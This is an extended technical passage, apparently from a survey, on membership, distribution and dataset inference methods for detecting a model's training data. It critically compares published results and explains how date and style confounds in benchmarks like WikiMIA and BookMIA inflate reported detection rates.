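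The scores worked much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than they did on average. Eight of the better methods had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.90 on a version with worked reasoning, compared with 0.59 across all the sources outside curated mathematics. With the 32-billion-parameter model, zlib separated GSM8K members from non-members almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

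Shi and colleagues do not identify the cause. Mathematics in general was not easier to detect, since forum posts about it scored 0.61. Those posts came from the same stage of training as GSM8K, so recency is also an unlikely explanation. Repetition can't be the whole reason, because ordinary web pages in the test appeared an average of nine times in the training data and were still hard to detect.

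The figures may be somewhat high because Shi and colleagues excluded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that a stricter filter of this kind raises AUCs by making non-members less like the training data. Matching the wording should limit this effect but may not remove it.

### Reading more than the token probabilities

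Several methods from 2026 use information that the older scores discard. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, LOS-Net, on the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities at each position, along with the probability and rank of the actual token. They point out that when a token has a probability of 0.5, the rest may be concentrated on one other token or spread across many, and the loss is the same in both cases.

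On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, LOS-Net had an AUC of 0.89 for Pythia-12B, compared with 0.76 for the loss and 0.77 for Min-K%. A version without the other tokens' probabilities got at most 0.75, so the full distributions clearly helped to separate members from non-members. But the non-members were excerpts from books published after 2023, while the members were from older books, many of them well known, so the network may have learned to recognise a book's age or fame. It often worked on language models it had not trained on, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a book's age and fame are the same whichever model is tested.

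memTrace, the method introduced in *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026), summarises how a model's internal activations change from layer to layer and which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. A classifier trained on labelled passages then predicts membership from this summary, which for Pythia-1B is 2,085 numbers per passage. On Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, memTrace had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for perplexity and 0.52 for Min-K%++. The middle layers were the most informative. Makhija and colleagues conclude that models contain evidence of membership that does not appear in their outputs.

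One of their own results casts doubt on this conclusion. The labels come from the Pile's training and test portions, so they are correct for models trained on the Pile. But the highest Wikipedia AUC, 0.90, was for LLaMA-7B, a Meta model whose training data are not public. Unless Meta happened to train on the Wikipedia articles in the Pile's training portion and leave out those in its test portion, the classifier must have found some other difference between the two groups. With 2,085 measurements per passage, it could detect subtle differences in the text. A text-only classifier, like the one Shi and colleagues used to check their benchmark, could test for such differences.

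Other methods use gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it trained on the passage. In *G-Drift MIA* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues changed the weights slightly to make a passage less likely and measured how the model's internal activations shifted. Most of their AUCs were above 0.93, but they had first fine-tuned the models to memorise the members strongly. Their non-members were questions about later events or questions paired with false answers, so they differed from the members in other ways too. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works on a passage that appeared once among trillions of training tokens. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes another gradient method and acknowledges that differences in difficulty and in exposure during training interfere with it and make it less reliable on new datasets.

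### Access to the probabilities

The methods differ greatly in how much access they require:

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | The probability of every token in the passage |
| Reference model | The same, from two models |
| Altered copies | The same, for the passage and every copy |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position |
| LOS-Net | The probability and rank of every token in the passage, the most likely alternatives, and labelled examples |
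| LiRA | The loss on the passage, and the means to train many similar models |
| memTrace | The model's internal activations, and labelled examples |
| G-Drift | The model's weights, with the ability to change them, and labelled examples |

Anyone with a model's weights can compute all of these except LiRA, though some methods also need labelled examples. Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that, when they wrote their paper, OpenAI's GPT models exposed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Providers can change such limits, so an investigator has to check them for the model and date in question.

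A list of the 20 most likely tokens is often not enough to compute even the loss. If the actual token isn't on the list, its probability must be below 1/21, or about 4.8%, but it could be 4% or 0.0004%. The token's loss differs by 9.2 between these two cases. This affects Min-K% most because it relies on these unlikely tokens. If an interface gives probabilities only for text that the model writes, the investigator also has to submit longer and longer openings of the passage and request the next token after each one.

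LOS-Net might be less affected by a short list of tokens. In one test, the ten most likely tokens held more than 99% of the total probability on average, and using ten instead of 1,000 lowered the AUC only from 0.73 to 0.72. But that test measured how well LOS-Net detected wrong answers, so the result may not apply to detecting training data.

Some methods need no probabilities. Rosenblat and colleagues' multiple-choice test of GPT-4o used only the model's answers. PETAL estimates perplexity from how close in meaning the model's predicted tokens are to the actual ones. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59 in a comparison by Ranjan and colleagues, although Ranjan and colleagues had trained the models to memorise the members.

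## Testing a whole dataset or population

A small difference in confidence is weak evidence about one passage, but it can be strong evidence about a whole group when measured over thousands of records. The claim it supports depends on the comparison. To test a population claim, an investigator compares a model's performance on two kinds of data, such as spring and winter photographs of birds. To test a dataset claim, the investigator compares records that the developer may have used with records of the same kind that the developer can't have used.

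### Choosing between two populations

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) treats a claim about the training population as a guessing game. A developer tosses a coin to choose between two populations, draws a training set from the chosen one and trains a model on it. The investigator, who has fresh samples from both populations and some access to the model, must say which population the developer used. A random guess is right half the time. In most of the paper's experiments, the two populations differ only in the share of records with some trait, such as the share of women.

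In the simplest strategy, the loss test, the investigator measures the model's average loss on a sample from each population and chooses the population with the lower loss. The samples don't overlap with the training data, so the test relies on how well the model fits each population in general, not on memorised records. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), a shorter paper, defines the test this way, while the longer paper compares accuracy instead.

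The loss test is unreliable when one population is easier to classify than the other. Suppose a bird classifier has an average loss of 0.30 on spring photographs and 0.50 on winter ones, a gap of 0.20. By the loss test, the developer used spring photographs. But winter photographs may be darker, and so harder for any classifier. To check, the investigator trains some reference models on spring photographs and others on winter ones. Both groups have a higher loss on winter photographs, by 0.35 for the spring-trained models and 0.20 for the winter-trained ones. The classifier's gap matches that of the winter-trained models, so the evidence favours training on winter photographs.

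How strongly the observed gap favours winter depends on how much the gap varies between models trained on the same population. If the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the observed gap is about 90 times as likely from a winter-trained model. If the standard deviation is 0.15, it is only 1.6 times as likely.

Suri and Evans's threshold test makes this kind of correction using just one of the two samples. The investigator trains 50 models on each population, measures their accuracy on both samples, and picks the sample that better separates the two groups of models. The threshold is the accuracy on that sample that best divides the groups. Whether the target model's accuracy falls above or below it indicates which population the model was trained on.

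An earlier method by Ganju and colleagues uses the model's weights instead of its answers, but needs more computation. The investigator trains 800 models on each population, then trains another network to predict from a model's weights which population it came from. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the model computes. The second network therefore processes each neuron separately and adds up the results for each layer, so that its prediction doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

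### How well the tests work

Suri and Evans compared the three methods on models that predict people's income from US census records. In one comparison, one training set had no white people and the other was 87% white. The loss test was right 50.1% of the time, the threshold test 92.4% and the weight classifier 99.9%. When the training sets were 38% and 65% women, the figures were 50%, 62.7% and 62.1%.

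Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy for that comparison of 38% with 65% women. Suri and Evans got the same result when they copied the original set-up, in which the developer and the investigator shared some records, and changing the share of women could also change the size of the training set or the share of high earners. Accuracy fell to 62% once they removed both problems, so most of the apparent success had come from something other than the share of women. In another experiment, on models that detect infected computers from network traffic, the weight classifier was almost perfect when the developer's and investigator's data came from the same pool, but was right only about 51% of the time when their data did not overlap.

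Some pairs of populations are much easier to tell apart than others, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare results. Suri and Evans convert it into a number of records that an investigator would have to draw from the training population to do equally well:

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r

Here ω is the test's accuracy, and r is the larger of two ratios: the smaller possible share of records with the trait divided by the larger, and the same ratio for records without it. If the training set is either 50% or 20% women, r is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an accuracy of 90% gives an n of about 2. By this measure, most of their tests revealed no more than one or two records would.

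This makes the tests sound weaker than they are, because the formula gives only a minimum. An investigator who saw the sex of two people from the training population could tell whether a given sex made up 50% or 20% of it with at most 70% accuracy. Reaching 90% would take about 16 people.

### Comparing every probability

The loss and threshold tests reduce each answer to a loss or to right or wrong. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, use all the class probabilities. They measure the distance between two models' answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical:

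D(N ‖ M) = Σ N(c) log( N(c) / M(c) )

N(c) and M(c) are the probabilities that a reference model and the target give to class c. Suppose the target gives a photograph 0.7 for robin and 0.3 for wren. A reference model trained on spring photographs gives 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.12. Another trained on winter photographs gives 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.02. The target therefore behaves more like the winter model on this photograph. The investigator averages the divergences over many photographs, half from each population, and repeats the comparison for many pairs of reference models. Each pair counts as one vote for the population whose model has the lower average divergence.

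The table shows how often three of the tests were right when the share of records with the trait was either 50% or 20%. The threshold and KL tests used 50 reference models per population.

| What the model predicts | Trait that varies | Threshold test | KL test | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | Women | 50.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Surgical procedure (Texas hospitals) | Women | 50.0% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
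| Smiling (celebrity photographs) | Women | 54.4% | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Open mouth (celebrity photographs) | Wavy hair | 52.0% | 56.8% | 92.0% |
| Age group (X-rays of hands) | Women | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The KL test usually beat the weight classifier, even though anyone who has the weights can also compute the model's answers. Suri and colleagues suggest that the relevant patterns are hard for a classifier to detect among so many weights. The clearest exception was wavy hair, which has almost no correlation with an open mouth and so should have little effect on a model's answers, but the weights still differed. Otherwise, a stronger correlation between the trait and the task didn't consistently make the KL test more accurate.

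The KL test depended less on exact confidence than one might expect. Suri and colleagues repeated it on models that returned only a label, treating the label as a probability of 0.99. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census models and from 85.3% to 77.8% on the celebrity photograph models. These figures are averages over training sets with between 0% and 100% women, each compared with one that was 50% women.

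### Reference models of the wrong kind

An outsider often doesn't know what kind of model the target is. To measure how much this matters, Suri and colleagues trained targets and reference models of different types on the census data. When the target was a neural network with two layers, two-layer reference models gave an average accuracy of 82.5% and three-layer ones 82.7%. Accuracy was 69.7% with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 56.6% with simple linear models, which is not much better than guessing. Accuracy depended on whether the reference models could learn patterns about as complex as those the target could learn.

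Targets that could learn only simple patterns revealed more about their data. The test was always right when both the target and the reference models were linear, and right 80.8% of the time when it compared a linear target with three-layer networks.

The reference models and the target can also use different features. Developers with little data often take a network that someone else has trained, use it to turn each image into a list of features, and train only a small classifier on top. When the reference models used features from such a network and the target had learned its own, average accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.2% on the X-rays and from 85.3% to 71.0% on the celebrity photographs.

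The test always selects one of the two candidate populations, even if the developer used neither, so a badly matched reference model produces no warning. If the candidates were spring and winter photographs, a classifier trained on autumn photographs would still be assigned to one of them. Suri and Evans acknowledge that their definition assumes two known candidates. They also tried estimating the share of women directly from the weights. The typical error was about 3 percentage points for the X-ray models and about 23 for the census models. For the share of white people, it was about 30 points, compared with about 32 for answering "50%" every time.

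### Training on a generator's images

*Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a commercial dispute. The owner of an image generator suspects that somebody trained a classifier on the generator's pictures without permission. The owner generates two sets of labelled pictures, trains a reference classifier on one set, and measures both classifiers' accuracy on the other. If the suspect's classifier is unusually inaccurate on that second set, the owner concludes that its training data came from elsewhere, and otherwise accuses the suspect of using the generator's pictures.

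The test was right for 99.7% of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but for only 78.6% of those trained on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and larger pictures. Only one in five classifiers had used the generator in question, so a test that never flagged any classifier would have been right 80% of the time. The published averages imply that on ImageNet-100 the test flagged about 74% of the classifiers that had used the generator and 20% of those that had not, a likelihood ratio of less than 4.

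The design also puts the burden of proof on the suspect. Weak data make it harder to show that the suspect's classifier is unusually inaccurate, so the accusation stands, whereas in an ordinary significance test weak data would leave it unproven. Xie and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem that compares the largest possible differences in accuracy between classifiers with the same source and between classifiers with different sources. The theorem doesn't rule out a small difference between two classifiers with different sources, and a good classifier trained on real photographs could also do well on generated ones.

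### Was this dataset used?

A population test can't settle whether a developer used one author's books, since other novels may have taught the model the same things. The author needs a comparison in which the population stays the same and only the possible use in training changes. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, propose one. The author supplies passages from the published books, along with comparable passages that nobody else has seen, for example from unpublished drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's loss then runs the test:

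1. Divide each group of passages into two halves.
2. Compute 52 scores for every passage, including the loss, zlib, Min-K% and several comparisons with altered copies and reference models.
3. Using the first halves, fit a linear formula that combines the scores to separate published passages from unpublished ones.
4. Apply the formula to the second halves, and use a t-test to check whether the published passages look more like training data.

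The formula is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. A score based on replacing words with synonyms separated training passages from others quite well for philosophy papers but did worse than chance for PubMed abstracts. The second halves are needed because some of the 52 scores will always separate two small groups by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to fresh passages.

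Maini and colleagues ran the procedure on Pythia-12B with 20 sources from the Pile. For each source, they used 1,000 passages from the training portion and 1,000 from the validation portion, which the developers had held back. Each test gave a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the developers had not used the data. The p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 sources and often around 10^−30. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the sources. The test worked better on larger models and less well on models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

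A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, since it would normally allow one false accusation in ten. But Maini and colleagues repeated each test with ten random divisions of the passages and combined the p-values with a strict rule:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_10)

Ten p-values of 0.01 give a combined value of 0.096, so all ten have to be small to pass.

They also looked for false positives by comparing two halves of the validation data, neither of which the model had trained on. The combined p-value was above 0.1 for every source. This is reassuring about the procedure, but the check is easy to pass because the two groups came from a random split of the same data, so they matched by design, and each had at most 500 passages.

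An author's published and unpublished passages may not match well. The formula learns to separate the two groups without information about which passages the model trained on, so it can learn any difference between them, such as an editor's changes to the published text. Maini and colleagues therefore require both groups to come from the same distribution, and drafts may not meet that condition.

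### Why pooling works

The power of these tests comes from averaging. Suppose that training on a passage raises its score by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. For one passage this is almost useless, with an AUC of about 0.53. But the average of many scores varies much less than a single score does. With n passages in each group, the t-statistic is expected to be about

t = d × √(n / 2)

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With 1,000 passages a side, t is 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 80 tests. With 4,000 a side, t is about 4.5, which chance would produce about once in 250,000. The evidence about any one passage hasn't improved at all.

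The same formula applies to differences that have nothing to do with training. Suppose the developer never used the books, but the published passages score 0.02 standard deviations higher because they contain fewer typing errors. With 1,000 passages in each group, t is 0.45, which is not statistically significant. With 100,000 in each group, t is 4.5 and the p-value is tiny. The p-value correctly indicates that the two groups differ, but the difference comes from the typing errors.

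The calculation also assumes that the passages are independent, but passages from the same book are not. Suppose the 1,000 passages on each side come from ten books, 100 from each, and scores within a book have a correlation of just 0.05. The variance of the average is then about six times as large as the formula assumes, and the true t is about 0.9 instead of 2.2. An investigator who treats every passage as separate evidence will be far too confident.

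Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how much pooling helps in practice. They used Pythia-6.9B and the Pile, combining each document's paragraph scores and then combining documents into collections of 500. The table gives the AUC at each level.

| Source | Paragraph | Document | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 |
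| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 |

Small increases in paragraph AUC could lead to large increases in collection AUC. Across all experiments, a paragraph AUC of 0.51 led to a collection AUC between 0.5 and 0.65, while 0.53 led to one between 0.6 and 0.9. Pooling did not help with GitHub code, where the AUC was 0.49 for paragraphs and 0.50 for collections. This is odd because GitHub was the easiest source in earlier tests by Duan and colleagues on other models from the same family.

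The results behind these averages vary a lot. For Hacker News, the standard deviation is 0.34 over five runs with different random choices, so some runs must have been close to perfect and others no better than guessing. Puerto and colleagues had only a few thousand unused documents for some sources, so they drew 1,000 overlapping collections from them. If those documents happened to be unusually easy or hard, that would affect every collection.

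To learn how to combine the scores, the researchers used 1,000 passages known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be. Normally, only the developer could provide the first group, so an author wouldn't have it.

Pooling worked much better on data that a model had recently trained on several times. Puerto and colleagues gave a smaller Pythia model four more passes over a set of Wikipedia articles. The AUC was still only 0.577 for paragraphs, but it was 0.997 for collections of 500 articles. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions step by step, the AUC was 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of 20.

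### Collections of images

*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues) adapts dataset inference to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. During training, the developer adds noise to an image and the model learns to predict that noise. The error in this prediction, called the loss, tends to be slightly lower for images from the training set. On eight large models, four existing attacks that test one image at a time did little better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 5.6% of the training images for any model.

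The pooled test compares an artist's published images with unpublished ones from the same source. It uses scores from existing attacks and three new measurements. The first is the model's prediction error at ten noise levels. The second replaces the parts of the image that most affect the loss with random noise and checks how well the model restores them. The third measures how much a small, deliberate change to the noisy image can reduce the error. A simple classifier combines all of these into one score per image, and a t-test compares the two groups' scores at a significance threshold of 0.01.

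For one model trained on COCO, a collection of about 80,000 captioned photographs, the test needed 70 published images to detect the use of the data. It needed more for models trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. With 1,000 images, it detected the use of the data almost every time for some of these models but only 25% of the time for the hardest one. For one ImageNet model, the new measurements reduced the number of images required from 20,000 to 2,000.

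With enough images, the test gave a significant result for some models even when more than half of the published images had not been in the training set. It can therefore help an artist who doesn't know which pictures a developer kept, but a significant result is evidence only that the developer used some of them.

When Dubiński and colleagues filled both groups with unused images, the average p-value was about 0.4 for every model, far above the threshold. Both groups came from the same held-out data, as in the Pile experiments. An artist's unpublished pictures, by contrast, might differ from the published ones because they are unfinished sketches or weren't good enough to publish.

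### Testing without probabilities

Some commercial models return only text, which rules out any test based on loss. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead uses the fine-tuning services many developers sell. The investigator asks the model to continue passages from one part of the suspect dataset, fine-tunes it on the rest, and then asks again. Xiong and colleagues expect the continuations to change more if the model had already trained on the dataset, because fine-tuning would revive patterns that later training had partly overwritten. The investigator repeats the procedure with data the model can't have seen and compares the size of the changes.

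On Pythia-410M, the method distinguished datasets used in training from unused ones with an AUC of 0.98, about 0.19 higher than Maini and colleagues' method when both had access only to the model's text. On GPT-3.5, it gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books thought to be in the training data and 0.71 for books that were not, at a cost of about $156. But the GPT-3.5 test used BookMIA, so the books' ages could explain part of the difference, as with LOS-Net.

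### What an extra example does to confidence

Dataset inference requires comparable data that the developer didn't use. CoDeC, a method described in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), works without such data. The investigator measures a language model's confidence on a record, then measures it again after placing another record from the same dataset before the first. If the dataset is new to the model, confidence usually rises because the added record provides information about the style, format and vocabulary to expect. If the model trained on the dataset, it has already learned these patterns, and the added text may disrupt sequences it has memorised.

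The dataset's score is the percentage of records on which the model's confidence falls when another record is placed before them. Suppose a record's average log probability per token is −2.0 when it appears alone. If the average rises to −1.8 after another record, the record counts as evidence against training. If it falls to −2.1, the record counts as evidence for training. The size of the change does not affect the score.

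Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models whose training data are public. CoDeC separated datasets used in training from unused ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib and 0.757 for the plain loss. They regard CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign and scores below 60% as no evidence of training.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The datasets not used in training were all published after the training data, and many were sets of test questions, while the ones used were mostly web pages, code and scientific papers. Seeing one mathematics question helps a model predict the format of the next more than seeing one web page helps it predict another, so confidence might rise more on the questions even if the model had trained on neither. Collections of very varied text scored up to 60% on models that had never seen them. Zawalski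 and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including an older one that can't have trained on it.

Experiments that changed the training and kept the dataset the same show more clearly that training raises the score. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on various datasets, including some that the models had not been trained on before, and the score rose above 90% every time.

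The score seems to rise when a model trains on the same kind of data, whether or not that data includes the same records. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, a model also had high scores on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. OLMo 7B's scores on its training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 477,000-step run, then hardly changed. At step 10,000 the model had completed about 2% of its training, so it had probably not yet seen most of the records in those datasets.

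CoDeC is therefore closer to a population test than to dataset inference, and Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. They consider this useful for checking benchmarks, since a developer who trains on rewritten test questions will also get a high score. It is a drawback for an author with a copyright claim, because training on other people's books in the same style might also produce a high score.

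The score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to any dataset. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on everything Zawalski and colleagues tried. Its developers had optimised it so heavily for conversation and reasoning that it kept predicting the end of the passage and the start of a chat, and its confidence fell even when a record was preceded by an exact copy of itself.

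## When the compared inputs differ in more than membership

To test whether a developer trained on certain texts, an investigator usually needs comparison texts that the developer can't have used. The safest choice is text published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. But then every suspected text is older than every comparison text, and a model may predict the older texts better because it learned from other text from that period. The same problem arises when the two groups come from different websites or were edited differently.

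The gap in average score between the two groups has two parts:

observed gap = (members' score − their score if the model had not trained on them) + (that second score − non-members' score)

Only the part of the gap caused by training on the inputs is evidence of membership. Suppose a model gives news stories from 2019 an average log probability of −2.50 per token and stories from 2024 an average of −2.80. The investigator sees only the total gap of 0.30. If the model would have given the older stories −2.52 without training on them, membership accounts for 0.02 of that gap and age for the other 0.28.

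### Two benchmarks built around a date

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced Min-K% and two collections for testing methods like it. WikiMIA contains excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. Its members come from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023, so it suits any model whose training data end between those dates. BookMIA contains 512-token excerpts from books. Its members come from books that GPT-3 had demonstrably memorised, and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on BookMIA with GPT-3.

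Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried to separate the members from the non-members without using a language model. They counted the common words in each text, trained a random forest (500 shallow decision trees that vote) on 80% of the texts, and tested it on the other 20%. A classifier that never queries LLaMA or GPT-3 can't detect what those models memorised, so its AUC should have been about 0.5. The table compares the classifier with the attacks that originally accompanied four of the collections.

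| Collection | AUC from word counts | AUC of the original attack | Some telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.94 | 0.88 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | 0.86 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Project Gutenberg, first and last tenths removed | 0.89 | – | colored, mediæval, a racial slur |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2007, 2010, prove |
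| arXiv abstracts | 0.60 | – | training, github |
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.61 | – | magnetic, people, surface |

Pages about events nearly always mention a year, so the WikiMIA classifier could rely mostly on dates. In BookMIA, the clues were formatting habits, such as whether a book used "didn't" or "did not".

The comparison is slightly unfair to Min-K% because the word counter, unlike Min-K%, learned from labelled examples. Min-K% may still detect some memorisation, but on these collections nobody can tell how much of its AUC comes from memorisation and how much from the age of the text. Meeus and colleagues count at least ten later methods tested on these or similar collections. LOS-Net, for example, has an AUC of 0.89 on BookMIA, which is lower than the AUC from word counts.

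### Matching the groups after the fact

Several of the researchers had built the Gutenberg collection for an earlier attack. The members were books added to the Project Gutenberg website before the release of OpenLLaMA, the model under attack, and the non-members were books added afterward. The researchers had recognized that the language of the two groups could differ, so they chose books whose original publication dates had a similar spread between 1850 and 1910 in both groups.

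Word counts still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Project Gutenberg adds standard text to the beginning and end of each book, and the wording of that text had changed over the years. When Meeus and colleagues then cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell only to 0.89. The books that had gone online later contained fewer old spellings and fewer offensive words, although both groups dated from the same decades.

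The arXiv collections also contain clues to their dates. In full papers, the years in the citations indicated the date. Abstracts rarely contain years, but the words "training" and "github" had become more common as research topics changed. In both cases, removing the most obvious clue lowered the AUC but left other clues.

A random split makes the search for clues unnecessary because chance alone decides which texts the developer trains on. Meeus and colleagues ran the word counter on the training and test portions of the Pile, where it should fail, and it did (first column below). They then ran it on two versions filtered by Duan and colleagues. The light filter removed non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. The heavy filter, which had raised Duan and colleagues' AUCs, removed those that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences.

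| Source | Random split | Light filter | Heavy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| General web pages | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PubMed Central | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GitHub | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Heavy filtering reintroduces the shift between members and non-members because the non-members that remain are unusual. On PubMed Central, it raised the AUC of a 12-billion-parameter model's loss to 0.780, but word counts alone reach 0.783.

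The GitHub row probably also explains why code looked so much easier to detect than other text in Duan and colleagues' main results. The loss had an AUC of 0.678 on code in those results, and word counts reach 0.679 on the lightly filtered version. So much code repeats that even a light filter leaves mostly outliers.

The lightly filtered data are a reasonable test if GitHub is excluded. Meeus and colleagues used them to test eleven attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, including five recent ones that supposedly improved on the older scores. The AUC was between 0.46 and 0.54 for every attack and every source.

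### Blind baselines for text and images

In the same week, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) published a similar result for eight collections in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their "blind" rules guess membership without using the model. One very crude rule, used on WikiMIA, extracted every date in an excerpt and guessed "member" if the latest one was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule caught 52% of members, compared with 43% for the best published attack. A word-count classifier caught 95%.

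The classifier's result on BookMIA could have come from recognising particular authors or characters. To check this, Das and colleagues repeated the test with no author appearing in both the classifier's training and test data. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, so most of the separation came from something more general than who wrote the book.

Das and colleagues also tested detection at the low false positive rates that an accusation requires. In one dataset, the members were all the arXiv papers in OpenLLaMA's training data, and the non-members were papers from the month after its cutoff. Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, whereas the best attack had identified 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. The rule works because a paper's citations show roughly how old it is, and very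 old papers in this dataset are certain to be members.

LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images for testing attacks on image generators, shows that members and non-members can look alike on average but still differ in rare details. Its members have English captions. The non-members came from a multilingual collection, so its builders translated their captions into English. They also discarded low-quality images and selected a subset whose captions a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members'. Yet a blind rule based on rare words and characters in the captions identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. Stray Russian letters were among the best clues, presumably because translation had removed them from the non-members.

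A year later, newer collections had the same problem. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended the blind tests to images, using standard measurements of texture and local shape in place of word counts. On a collection of Flickr photographs, their blind classifier had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the best attack. On a collection that included pictures made by the image generator DALL-E, the blind classifier scored above 0.99 and the best attack 0.84. An updated version of WikiMIA was no better than the original, with a blind AUC above 0.99. On a version designed to be harder, the blind AUC was only 0.58 and the best attack's was 0.64, which leaves some room for real memorisation but not much.

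Emelyanov and colleagues found little difference between the members and non-members in LAION-MI. Their rule identified 1.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to chance. But they examined the images, whereas Das and colleagues had examined the captions. A blind test can detect only differences that its features capture, so a result near chance doesn't rule out other differences.

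### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat and colleagues applied a date-based comparison to a commercial model in their study of O'Reilly books. For GPT-4o, they compared 19 books from 2020 to 2022 with five from 2024. Across the 95 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.82 means the older book had the higher recognition score in about 78.

The multiple-choice quiz from *DE-COP* (2024) is less exposed to this problem than a raw confidence score. Its paraphrases mention the same products and dates as the real paragraph, so word counts can't reveal the answer in the way they revealed membership in WikiMIA. In the original experiments, people did badly on the quiz whether or not the book was recent, so an obvious clue is unlikely.

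Still, the quiz is fair only if a reader who had seen none of the books would find the older and newer ones equally hard. GPT-4o picked the real paragraph 78% of the time on books published after its cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of its success therefore came from telling human prose from machine paraphrase. If writers in 2024 used chatbots to polish their drafts, for instance, their paragraphs would be harder to tell from paraphrases, and GPT-4o would score higher on the older books even if it had trained on neither group.

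To guard against such effects, Rosenblat and colleagues point to GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff but an AUC of only 0.56 on the paywalled text. However, it picked the real paragraph in the newer books only 57% of the time, so it may also be worse at detecting differences in style. It is also a smaller model and may memorise less. The comparison makes a crude effect of age less likely but doesn't rule out a subtle one.

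A better check keeps the same model and moves the cutoff date. If writing style drifted steadily, splitting the books at an earlier, false cutoff should separate them about as well as splitting them at the real one. For GPT-4o, the false cutoffs before October 2023 gave paragraph-level AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58, and the real one gave 0.635. This favours training as the explanation, though the 95% interval for the real cutoff (0.504 to 0.750) includes all the values from the false cutoffs.

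Some false cutoffs *after* the real one gave even higher AUCs, which should not happen if all five newer books were unseen. Rosenblat and colleagues found that O'Reilly had released draft chapters of two of the five before the cutoff. GPT-4o recognised one of these, *Building Green Software*, about as often as the older books. Dropping it raised the AUC for all paragraphs from 0.79 to 0.86, so they regard their main estimate as conservative. That is reasonable, but they questioned the labels only after seeing the odd result. The early releases also leave only three books that were certainly unavailable before the cutoff.

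They also shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" among the books 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC as high as 0.82 on the paywalled text, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the test can't separate the effect of training from the effect of age, because the two coincide in this sample.

With so few books, AUCs also vary a lot with the choice of paragraphs. When Rosenblat and colleagues used only the last free passage before the paywall in each chapter, GPT-4o Mini had an AUC of 0.79, even though it was supposed to recognise almost nothing.

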